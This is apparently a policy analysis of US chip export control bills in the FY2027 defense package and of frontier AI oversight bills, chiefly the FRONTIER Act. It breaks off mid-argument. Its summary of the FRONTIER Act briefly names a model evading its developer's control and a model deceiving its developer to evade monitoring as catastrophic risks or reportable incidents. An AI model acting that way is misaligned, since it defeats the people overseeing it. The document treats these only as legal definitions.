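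If the negotiators kept this design, the ban would remain in place after 18 months, but BIS would gain the power to loosen it. Banks's office says only that the act extends the president's current policy for 18 months, which could mean either this or that the ban would expire.

#### An exemption for American cloud companies

The bill would also relax some controls. BIS would have 90 days to write rules for "trusted United States persons", a status that large cloud companies would probably seek. A trusted company could send covered chips to its own data centers in most countries without the usual license. It would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership by investors from countries of concern to 10 percent, meet security standards, know its customers and submit to annual audits or attestations.

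The November 2025 rewrite of the GAIN AI Act contained a similar benefit. This kind of exemption gives cloud companies a reason to support a bill that Nvidia has reasons to oppose, since the bill restricts chip sellers and the exemption helps some of their biggest customers.

Faisal reports that the December version also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers, through language backed by Senator David McCormick. McCormick leads the Senate companion to the Remote Access Security Act, so the stand-alone bill may reach the president as part of this one.

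### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would help the government find out whether a chip is still where the exporter said it would be, but it would not forbid any sale. According to Faisal, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would count.

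One option is to check a chip's location by "ping". A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the time sets a maximum distance. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because network delays can make a nearby chip seem distant.

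Audits need no change to the chip, but the owner may be able to prepare for them. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so a smuggler could bring chips back or hide other evidence before the inspectors arrived. The text supports this objection because it does not require surprise visits, though Commerce could still require them in its rules.

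The same article criticizes the one-year limit as too slow and notes that the May 2025 version set shorter limits. Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened them. The department could act sooner than the limit requires.

The requirement also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques feasible on the date of enactment. This wording protects companies from having to install technology that does not work, but it gives a reluctant department grounds to require little.

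Representative Bill Huizenga filed the bill's language as an amendment to the House defense bill in late June. The text on the House website also directs the Secretary of Commerce to analyze the costs of the mechanisms and recommend a technically feasible, cost-effective set. The secretary would have to consult companies in the supply chain and experts in fields such as hardware security, privacy and export compliance.

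Nvidia has already started to do something similar. Faisal reports that in the week of the hearing, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The announcement weakens the argument that tracking is impractical, at least for large data centers. But Nvidia can drop the policy at any time, and smugglers are unlikely to install the software.

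Tracking would not reveal a Chinese company that rents a chip over the internet, because the chip would be exactly where it should be.

### The MATCH Act

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, concerns chipmaking equipment, especially tools from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. ASML makes lithography machines, which print the patterns of a chip's circuits on silicon wafers.

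BIS already limits what American companies may sell to China's advanced chip factories. If a factory can buy an equivalent machine from a Dutch or Japanese supplier, the American company loses the sale and China still gets the machine. The United States has negotiated with allies about this for years, and the MATCH Act would set a deadline for those talks.

According to Faisal, the bill would restrict sales and servicing of the foreign companies' equipment but give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. If a government missed the deadline, the United States could set the rules for that government's companies itself. BIS already claims authority over some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, as advanced chipmaking tools generally do.

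In June Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, filed the bill's text as an amendment with the House Rules Committee. Its opening statement says the United States and its allies have an advantage in the technologies behind advanced computing, including equipment and software for making chips. The bill relies on this shared advantage, since the United States cannot cut off the supply of such tools by restricting only its own companies.

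Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software support. A ban on new sales would not stop the many machines China has already bought, but a ban on servicing them would gradually reduce what they could produce.

The negotiators softened this part of the bill. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but the new wording would let them do so with US permission. The effect depends on how BIS handles the requests. Refusing nearly all of them would be close to a ban, while approving most would change little for Chinese factories.

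ASML has told investors that China will account for about 20 percent of its revenue this year. Much of the bill's cost would therefore fall on a company outside the United States, and the Dutch government would have to choose between sharing that cost and resisting an ally.

### How the package came together

The House and Senate began with separate defense bills, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Mast, Baumgartner and Huizenga each tried to add one of the three chip bills to the House version in June. The House narrowly passed its bill in July.

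The House bill probably contains none of the three. The July and December reports on the package trace it to the Senate and later talks between leaders, and mention no House counterpart. The GAIN AI Act was in the same position a year earlier.

In the Senate, news broke on 14 July that the manager's amendment would contain all three chip bills. Banks's office announced that day that he had "secured" the AI OVERWATCH Act's place in the defense bill. But the Senate had not adopted the amendment and could not start debate on the defense bill. Democrats voted against opening debate that afternoon because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to a report that Banks's office reposted. Republicans lacked the 60 votes needed to proceed without them.

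The chip bills did not cause the delay. Elizabeth Warren, one of their main Democratic supporters, had pushed with Banks to add them. But using the defense bill to pass the chip measures means that any dispute over war or spending also delays them, as the vote showed. According to Cooper and Burke, the Senate text was still the committee's version in mid-October, three months after Banks's announcement.

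Leaders then worked on a final text, much as they had in 2025. The House had passed its first version in July by only four votes, and the final bill had to win 60 votes in the Senate, so it needed provisions that Democrats liked. This probably helped the three chip bills, which had strong Democratic support and added little to the cost that Democrats were objecting to.

Tim Scott's approval on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, removed the last obstacle. In November, lawmakers' scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with China had increased the pressure on Congress to act. The timing suggests that this pressure helped persuade Scott, but he may have been waiting for changes in the text, such as the softer servicing rule.

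#### The White House

The White House had taken no public position on the bills by mid-July and does not appear to have taken one since. Last year it lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, so its silence this year may mean that it is less opposed, or that officials were pressing for changes in private.

Banks has made the AI OVERWATCH Act easier for the president to accept by presenting it as support for the president's policy. Banks's office says the bill codifies the export limits in the administration's rule on H200-class chips. The Blackwell ban does codify those limits, but the April text would also have ended the H200 licenses that the administration had granted.

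In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions. Warren responded by pressing Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table. The article comes from a small AI news site, and its account of private lobbying deserves some caution, though it matches what Nvidia did in 2025.

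Nvidia's public position may have changed by December. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. In his prepared testimony, he said that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. None of this commits the company to supporting the final text.

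### The arguments over the bills

Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act argue that the United States leads by more in chips than in any other resource. FDD Action (2026) cites Lin Junyang, an AI leader at Alibaba, who said the American advantage in computing power might be "one to two orders of magnitude", or ten to a hundred times. If so, large chip sales would give away the lead that matters most. FDD Action also wants American customers served before Chinese ones, and the bill would pursue this through its certification on supply.

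The Chip Security and MATCH Acts answer the objection that a sales ban fails if China can smuggle chips or make its own. Rocco presents the three bills as a set for this reason in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. At the December hearing, Warren described the aim as no chips for China, no equipment to make them, and a tag on every chip that leaves the country.

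Banks also cited public opinion, saying that over 60 percent of Americans did not want to send the highest-end chips to China. The survey he cited, from the Ronald Reagan Institute, found 57 percent in favor of strict limits on such sales and 36 percent opposed. A larger share, 64 percent, said chip trade policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage ahead of letting American firms sell abroad. Both results favor the bills, but neither question covered their terms or costs.

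The technology industry has significant objections to all three bills, though different companies are lobbying on each. Chip designers mainly risk losing the Chinese market for good. Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, but it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Toolmakers have more to lose right away because they have large sales in China now.

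*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) also reported criticism from China in July, two days after news of the Senate package broke. China's opposition is weak evidence about the bills' merits, since a government would object to controls that insulted it even if they did it no harm.

The main dispute is whether selling American chips slows China's own chip industry, as opponents of the GAIN AI Act argued last year. Supporters of the new bills reply that China will pursue independence in chips whatever the United States does, so the sales only help China in the meantime.

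The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the government to produce a strategy that determines whether China would stop or reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it had access to American ones. The strategy must also estimate what China could do with only its own chips and equipment. Congress would receive these findings after the ban on restricted chips had begun, and the bill would not lift the ban even if they supported its opponents. Opponents can fairly object that this sets the policy before gathering the evidence. Supporters can answer that Congress or BIS could relax a ban later, but chips already sold cannot be taken back.

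The MATCH Act could also weaken the case against the AI OVERWATCH Act. Critics fear that a ban on chips would speed up Chinese chip production, but China needs machines for that production, so limits on the machines would reduce the risk. However, Chinese factories could use the 150-day period to buy tools and spare parts before the rules take effect.

### A dated example

Suppose the president signed a defense bill containing all three acts on 18 December 2026, and every time limit in them began that day. The date is plausible because the president signed last year's bill on 18 December.

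| Date | What happens | Who must act or comply |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 | All three acts become law, and the ban on the most powerful chips begins | BIS and chip exporters |
| 18 March 2027 | Rules for trusted American companies fall due (90 days) | BIS |
| 17 May 2027 | The period for allies to align their controls ends (150 days) | Partner governments, then toolmakers |
| 18 December 2027 | The requirement for chip security mechanisms falls due (one year) | Commerce, then chip exporters |
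| 18 June 2028 | The minimum period of the chip ban ends (18 months) | BIS or Congress, if either wants to change the ban |

All three acts would count as enacted on 18 December 2026, but only the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban would clearly be in force that day. BIS could no longer license Blackwell chips for Chinese buyers. ASML could still service its machines in China, and exporters could still ship chips abroad without any tracking.

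If Commerce used its full year, the ban and the tracking requirement would overlap for only six months. For the first twelve months of the ban, the government would look for smuggled chips with its current methods. Smuggling might be most profitable during that period, because buyers in China could no longer get the chips legally.

The 18-month term would also give President Trump's administration more time to change the policy after the ban expired. If the ban began on 18 December 2026, the 18-month version would end seven months before his term ends on 20 January 2029, while the two-year version would end about a month before.

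The dates in this example would change if the final act followed the April text, which starts the freeze on thresholds when Commerce delivers its strategy. If Commerce took six months, until 18 June 2027, an 18-month freeze would last until 18 December 2028. A longer delay could extend the freeze into the next president's term.

A late veto could leave Congress little time to override it. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, for reasons unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. If this year's bill reached him on 18 December, he would have until 30 December to act on it. If he vetoed it that day, Congress would have about four days to override him before its term ended on 3 January. If the override failed, the three bills would expire.

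## Domestic frontier AI oversight bills at the same stages

Congress has not enacted a frontier AI oversight bill, and neither chamber has passed one. These bills would impose testing, reporting, licensing or similar duties on US developers of the most capable AI models, or create a federal body to evaluate those models. Four have cleared a committee since 2023, and three expired in January 2025. The fourth, which would write the government's AI testing center into law, will expire on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

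ECRA already lets BIS decide who may buy American chips, so chip export measures mostly adjust an existing power. No comparable statute lets a federal agency require an American company to test a model before releasing it in the United States. The BIS letter that led Anthropic to suspend access to two models in June 2026 relied on export law.

### Bills that cleared committee in 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee approved two of the bills on 31 July 2024. One of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have authorized the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The committee's announcement, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, uses "passes" for a committee vote, and the full Senate never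 took up the bill. Senators had hoped to attach it to must-pass legislation, but it did not get into the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The bill therefore counts as reported, not as inserted and stripped.

The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, from Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, went further. It would have required companies to assess the risks of certain AI systems and certify that they met federal standards. The bill classified systems by use rather than capability, so a modest program that helped run a power grid could have faced stricter duties than a leading chatbot. It might not count as a frontier bill under a strict definition, but this section includes it because it is the only one of the four that would have put binding duties on companies.

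Thune became Senate majority leader in January 2025 and has since had more influence than anyone over which bills reach the Senate floor. No frontier AI oversight bill appears to have reached the floor.

In the House, the Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in September 2024. The bill, written by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have created a NIST center to evaluate AI systems. The bill also expired without a floor vote, and Obernolte tried again in the next Congress.

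### A voluntary bill: the AI Security and Innovation Act

The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It could do this without Congress because no statute creates the center. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would create the center in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June 2026.

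The bill's substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026) directs the center to set up a process for developers to enter voluntary agreements with its director. Under these agreements, the center would evaluate developers' systems for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Some of this work could be classified. Companies located in countries the government treats as foreign adversaries could not take part.

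Suppose a company finishes a model that can find software flaws faster than any previous system. If the company has an agreement, government specialists can test the model, perhaps using classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work, and warn the company about what they find. Without an agreement, the company can release the model without that test. Under the voluntary process, the center cannot delay a release in either case.

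Some companies would still have good reasons to sign. The center can draw on government weapons expertise that a private lab cannot easily hire, and a clean result could reassure customers. But a company would have the least reason to volunteer if it expected a bad result, which is when outside testing matters most.

The committee also adopted amendments by voice vote that add to the center's work. One covers standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Others cover research into why models behave as they do, and trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

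The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient." He offered and withdrew two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million a year and one to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to revisit the amount. Authorizing even $100 million would not provide the money, because appropriators decide each year how much the center gets.

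Enactment would change little in practice at first, because the center already exists, has some funding and tests models. But a statute would make it harder for a later administration to close the center or change its mission without Congress.

#### One idea in several bills

At least three other texts from 2026 would also give the center a legal basis:

- **S. 3952.** Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February with Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, according to the text from the U.S. Congress. The bill would also create prize competitions to speed up AI research, as MeriTalk reported.
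- **H.R. 8516.** The opening title of this House bill, also from the U.S. Congress, begins with a section on the center.
- **The Great American AI Act.** Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released this broad proposal in June as a discussion draft, which is a text that members publish for comment before introducing a bill.

Of the four bills, only H.R. 9363 appears to have won a committee vote. AI testing legislation has reached the same stage as in 2024, with the same House sponsor and committee, so news about all four bills could make Congress seem to be moving faster than it is.

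### A mandatory bill: the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan also wrote the main mandatory bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925. It would impose binding duties on the largest developers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. They introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee that day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action as of early September, and the bill does not appear to have had a committee vote.

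#### Who would have to comply

The bill applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. Later work on a model counts toward the total. For example, the bill would apply if a company used 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ to refine it, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

Under the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), duties increase with the size of the company. The bill's financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

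| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially changed model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the government, and report catastrophic risks |
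| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organization to assess its safety measures continuously |

A company must pass both money tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, where it would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit. This seems to be a weakness, because a company with no product yet can still train a very capable model and use it internally.

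The thresholds could also become too high over time. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, and this official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training methods improve, developers may be able to train dangerously capable models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

#### What the duties would be

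The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model must materially contribute to it in at least one of these ways:

- giving help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
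- evading the control of its developer or user

Thousands of small frauds that together cost victims $2 billion would probably fall outside the definition, because no single incident would be large enough. A fall in a company's share price would not count as property damage.

A large developer's safety framework would have to explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, protects the model's weights from theft, and decides whether to release the model or use it internally. The company would have to follow its framework, and an auditor would check each year whether it had. Apart from the auditor's fee, neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other.

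All frontier developers would have to report "critical safety incidents". These include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception that a developer deliberately provoked in a test would not count. That exception matters because companies often build tests to provoke such deception and publish the results.

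An independent verification organization would judge whether the very large companies' safety measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions, because both the benefits and the chance of a catastrophe are hard to estimate.

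The bill would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified did not meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but the developer would choose and hire its verifier, which creates pressure to be lenient. To address this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and requires an annual Government Accountability Office report on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

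#### The power to stop a model

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could then take these steps:

1. Issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. It would expire after 45 days.
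2. Issue a final order, with written findings, that would last 90 days.
3. Renew the final order, but only on the basis of a new finding.

If the provisional order lasted its full term and a final order followed immediately, the model would be restricted for 135 days before the secretary needed a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. For most other duties the maximum would be $1 million per violation per day, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

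This is a weaker control than a licensing system. A chip exporter needs BIS's permission before a restricted sale, while an AI developer under the FRONTIER Act could release a model without permission unless the government acted to stop it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, nonetheless calls the emergency power a unique feature of the bill.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. BIS could presumably still send letters like the one that affected Anthropic if it relied on other grounds, but a company would have a new argument against them.

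#### When it would bind anyone

If the president signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027, after its sponsors had reintroduced it in the new Congress, the under secretary would have until 28 December 2027 to set rules for licensing verifiers and minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The sponsors' summary gives no delay for the emergency power, so the secretary could apparently use it from the day of signature.

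The bill would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the kind of law the bill targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the prohibition covers existing state laws. If it does, and it takes effect at signature, developers could have a year with neither state nor federal framework requirements. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect minors, and state attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal duties.

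### Proposals that have not had a committee vote

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act. The earlier draft ran to nearly 300 pages and drew substantial criticism for overriding state laws, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft combined provisions from several existing bipartisan bills on subjects including fraud, cybersecurity and the workforce. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* judged the rules for frontier models the most important part for many developers and companies that deploy AI.

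The draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, and a safety group argued that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the sponsors moved the frontier rules into a separate bill. They left out the testing center, which H.R. 9363 already covered, and a section of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) that would have protected AI whistleblowers from retaliation.

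Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the standalone AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect employees who report AI security flaws or violations of law. It applies to AI companies generally, not only to frontier developers. This section includes it because, like the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act among the export measures, it would help the government learn about violations from insiders.

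The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is stricter than the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to an Energy Department testing program, and would bar developers that did not comply from releasing them. Neither this bill nor Grassley's appears to have had a committee vote.

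Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and several colleagues introduced an earlier strict bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616), in December 2024. It would have set up a Commerce Department office to review frontier models for extreme risks. Its text also covers large data centers, so the bill is close to the border between domestic oversight and controls on computing power. It expired about two weeks after its introduction, and Romney retired.

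Senate negotiators were also working on a broader text in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm (a duty of care), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Under the counting rules, a draft counts only once a member introduces it, and this one does not appear to have become a numbered bill.

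The administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, released in March 2026, states what the White House wants from Congress and places no duties on companies, so it does not count either. Legis1 connects it to the House Science Committee's session in June.

### AI laws that do not oversee frontier models

Congress has passed laws on AI, so a looser definition of frontier AI oversight would change the domestic count considerably. The best-known is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic images made with AI. Online platforms had a year to prepare, and since May 2026 they have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

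The law places duties on people who publish images and on the sites that host them. It does not require the company that trained the model behind a fake image to test or report anything, so it does not meet the definition of a frontier AI oversight bill. A bill from Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, falls outside the definition for the same reason. It would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

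The annual defense acts are harder to classify. The act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses and a committee to study the military implications of more advanced AI. These duties fall on the Pentagon as a customer, so they don't cover models the military never buys, however dangerous those models are.

One provision that comes closer to regulating developers directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to build the requirements into its contracts. A company that wanted to sell a frontier model to the military could have to protect the model's weights to the government's standard. This count excludes the provision because it is a purchasing condition, which a company could avoid by not selling to the Pentagon. A reader who includes it would conclude that Congress has already enacted a frontier-related duty.

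More such provisions may follow. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for the fiscal 2027 defense bill to protect safety, ethics and legal obligations as the Pentagon develops AI. Those rules would also apply to the government's conduct.

The $10 million for the testing center also stays out, because the count of export measures excludes the spending laws that fund BIS.

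### The attempts to bar state AI laws

Congress came closest to legislating on AI developers in 2025, with a proposal that would have reduced their duties. In May the House passed its budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models and systems. Senators replaced the ban with a version that used federal broadband money to pressure states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a five-year compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the proposal's main Senate sponsor, then withdrew her support and offered an amendment to delete the provision. The Senate adopted it 99–1 on 1 July 2025.

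The proposed federal limit on state laws belongs in the "inserted and stripped" category with the GAIN AI Act, but the Senate removed the limit by a recorded vote. The near-unanimous result overstates how many senators opposed it. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision because the compromise had collapsed and he had already lost.

Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again by November 2025. They wanted to add it to the fiscal 2026 defense bill, but leaders left it out of the final text. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Thune calling the measure "controversial" and describing both sides as "kind of dug in." The article also describes a $150 million lobbying fight. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied for the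 GAIN AI Act, was a leading group on the side seeking to protect state laws.

The proposed ban on state AI laws does not appear to have been in either chamber's version of the defense bill, so leaders declined to add it rather than removed it. The two attempts in 2025 would count as one entry, since each measure counts once per Congress, but they do not belong among the oversight bills because a ban on state laws places no duty on any developer.

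A week or so after the defeat, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The 2025 proposals would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones, but the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft all pair limits on states with federal duties. This gives members who want oversight a reason to accept the limits. But a single bill now needs agreement on two disputed questions, and opponents of either part can block both.

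### Export and domestic measures side by side

The table places each measure at the furthest stage it had reached by 7 December 2026, with a separate entry for each Congress.

| Furthest stage | Chip export measures | Frontier AI oversight bills |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | **1**: transparency act (2025) | **0** |
| Passed one chamber | **3**: Remote Access Security Act (2024 and 2026), Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (2026) | **0** |
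| Inserted and stripped | **1**: GAIN AI Act (2025) | **0** |
| Reported | **21**: earlier transparency bill and ENFORCE Act (2024), sixteen bills from the April 2026 session, and the three chip bills proposed for the defense bill | **4**: Future of AI Innovation Act, AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, and AI Advancement and Reliability Act (all 2024), and AI Security and Innovation Act (2026) |
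| Total past introduction | **26** | **4** |
| Introduced only | Not counted | At least **6**, including the FRONTIER Act |

Export measures have gone further than frontier AI oversight bills at every stage. Both chambers have taken up chip export bills on the floor, and the House has done so in each Congress. No frontier AI oversight bill appears to have had a floor vote in either chamber. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The Science Committee's ten bills from June probably make up most of the eleven.

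The numbers are too small to show that frontier oversight bills are harder to pass once they clear a committee. Five of the 26 export entries, or 19 percent, went further than a committee vote. If each of the four domestic bills had the same 19 percent chance, the probability that all four stopped at committee would be about 43 percent. Counting the ten April bills that refer to ECRA as one entry would make the share five of 17 and lower that probability to about 25 percent. Neither figure is low enough to rule out bad luck. Both also assume that the bills' outcomes are independent, but bills from the same committee session are not.

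The gap in the number of bills that cleared committee is more reliable, but it depends heavily on the session of 22 April 2026, which accounts for 16 of the 26 export entries. Without that session, the totals would be ten export entries and four domestic ones.

The top row depends even more on how laws are classified. If it counted only laws that name chips or computing power, the transparency act would drop out and neither column would have an enacted measure.

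The export count is also broader than the domestic one. It includes bills on BIS's computer systems and hiring because they affect how the government controls chips, while the domestic count leaves out nine of the Science Committee's ten June bills. Two of those nine nearly meet the definition. H.R. 9333 would set up a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI systems, and H.R. 6461 would develop voluntary templates for documenting models.

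A domestic count as broad as the export one would include all ten June bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Durbin's deepfake bill and the attempt to bar state laws. It would have at least one measure enacted, one passed by a single chamber, one inserted and then stripped, and 13 reported, which is close to the export column. But it would be a worse guide to frontier AI oversight, because most of the additions concern images, education or research, and one would have weakened oversight.

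The 2024 transparency bill reached the House floor after its committee vote, and if the House passed it, its entry moves up a row. If a committee votes to report the FRONTIER Act, the number of reported domestic bills would rise from four to five, and it would be the first of the five to impose binding duties on developers selected by the power of their models.

The largest change to these counts could come within weeks, if the president signs a defense bill that contains the three chip bills. Enacted export measures would then rise from one to four, and reported ones would fall from 21 to 18. No frontier AI oversight bill appears to be in that package.

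## What counts as progress: enactment, momentum or effect on policy

Since 2023, 26 chip export measures have advanced past introduction, and one has become law. Whether that counts as progress depends on the test used. Under an enactment test, only binding law counts. Under a momentum test, votes, stages reached and cosponsors also count, because they make enactment more likely. Under an effect test, a bill counts if it changes what the executive branch or companies do, even if it never passes.

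The tests can rank the same measures in opposite orders. The transparency act is the only measure that passes the enactment test, but BIS loosened the rules on H200-class chips five months after the president signed it. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the use of chips over a network, has failed the enactment test twice but does well on momentum. Commerce has since adopted a rule on the same subject.

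### The case for each test

The best argument for measuring progress by enactment is that nobody can exaggerate it. A law has a date, a text and a public law number, and a court can enforce it. A senator's office, by contrast, can announce that it has "secured" a provision months before any vote, as Jim Banks's office did in July 2026. Enactment is also the only one of the three measures that binds a president who changes his mind.

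However, the enactment test doesn't count a measure as progress until it becomes law. The rules on American investment in Chinese technology would not have counted on 17 December 2025, the day before the president signed them, despite 29 months of drafting, defeat and revision. The test also counts a law that BIS has barely carried out the same as one that takes effect at once. Four years after Congress gave the executive branch more power to stop Americans from helping foreign intelligence agencies, a senator was still asking Commerce to finish the regulations.

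Supporters of the momentum test can point out that, over the same 29 months, each failed attempt at the investment rules produced finished text and a clearer idea of whose objections mattered. People outside Congress also have to plan before a bill passes. The Dutch government would have only 150 days to respond to the MATCH Act, so it has good reason to follow the bill now. Chow described the July plan to put three chip bills in the defense bill as a new escalation in the technology rivalry, although the Senate had not yet adopted the amendment containing them.

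The effect test is based on the purpose of export controls, which is to change who gets chips. A bill can do that without becoming law, because BIS already has broad authority under ECRA and the bill may persuade officials to use it. Some members may introduce bills mainly for that reason. Companies may also respond to a pending bill. On 30 November 2026, while the Chip Security Act was in the defense negotiations, Nvidia announced that overseas cloud customers would have to adopt software that can track its processors.

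But effects are hard to attribute, and they can be the opposite of what was intended. Chinese AI companies tried to rent more Nvidia computing capacity abroad in November because they expected Washington to restrict it. If those deals went through, the threat of a law sped up the trade that the law was meant to stop.

### Do large majorities predict laws?

The momentum argument has two premises and a conclusion:

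1. Chip bills win large majorities that include both parties.
2. Bills that win such majorities usually become law.
3. The votes already won are therefore real progress toward a law.

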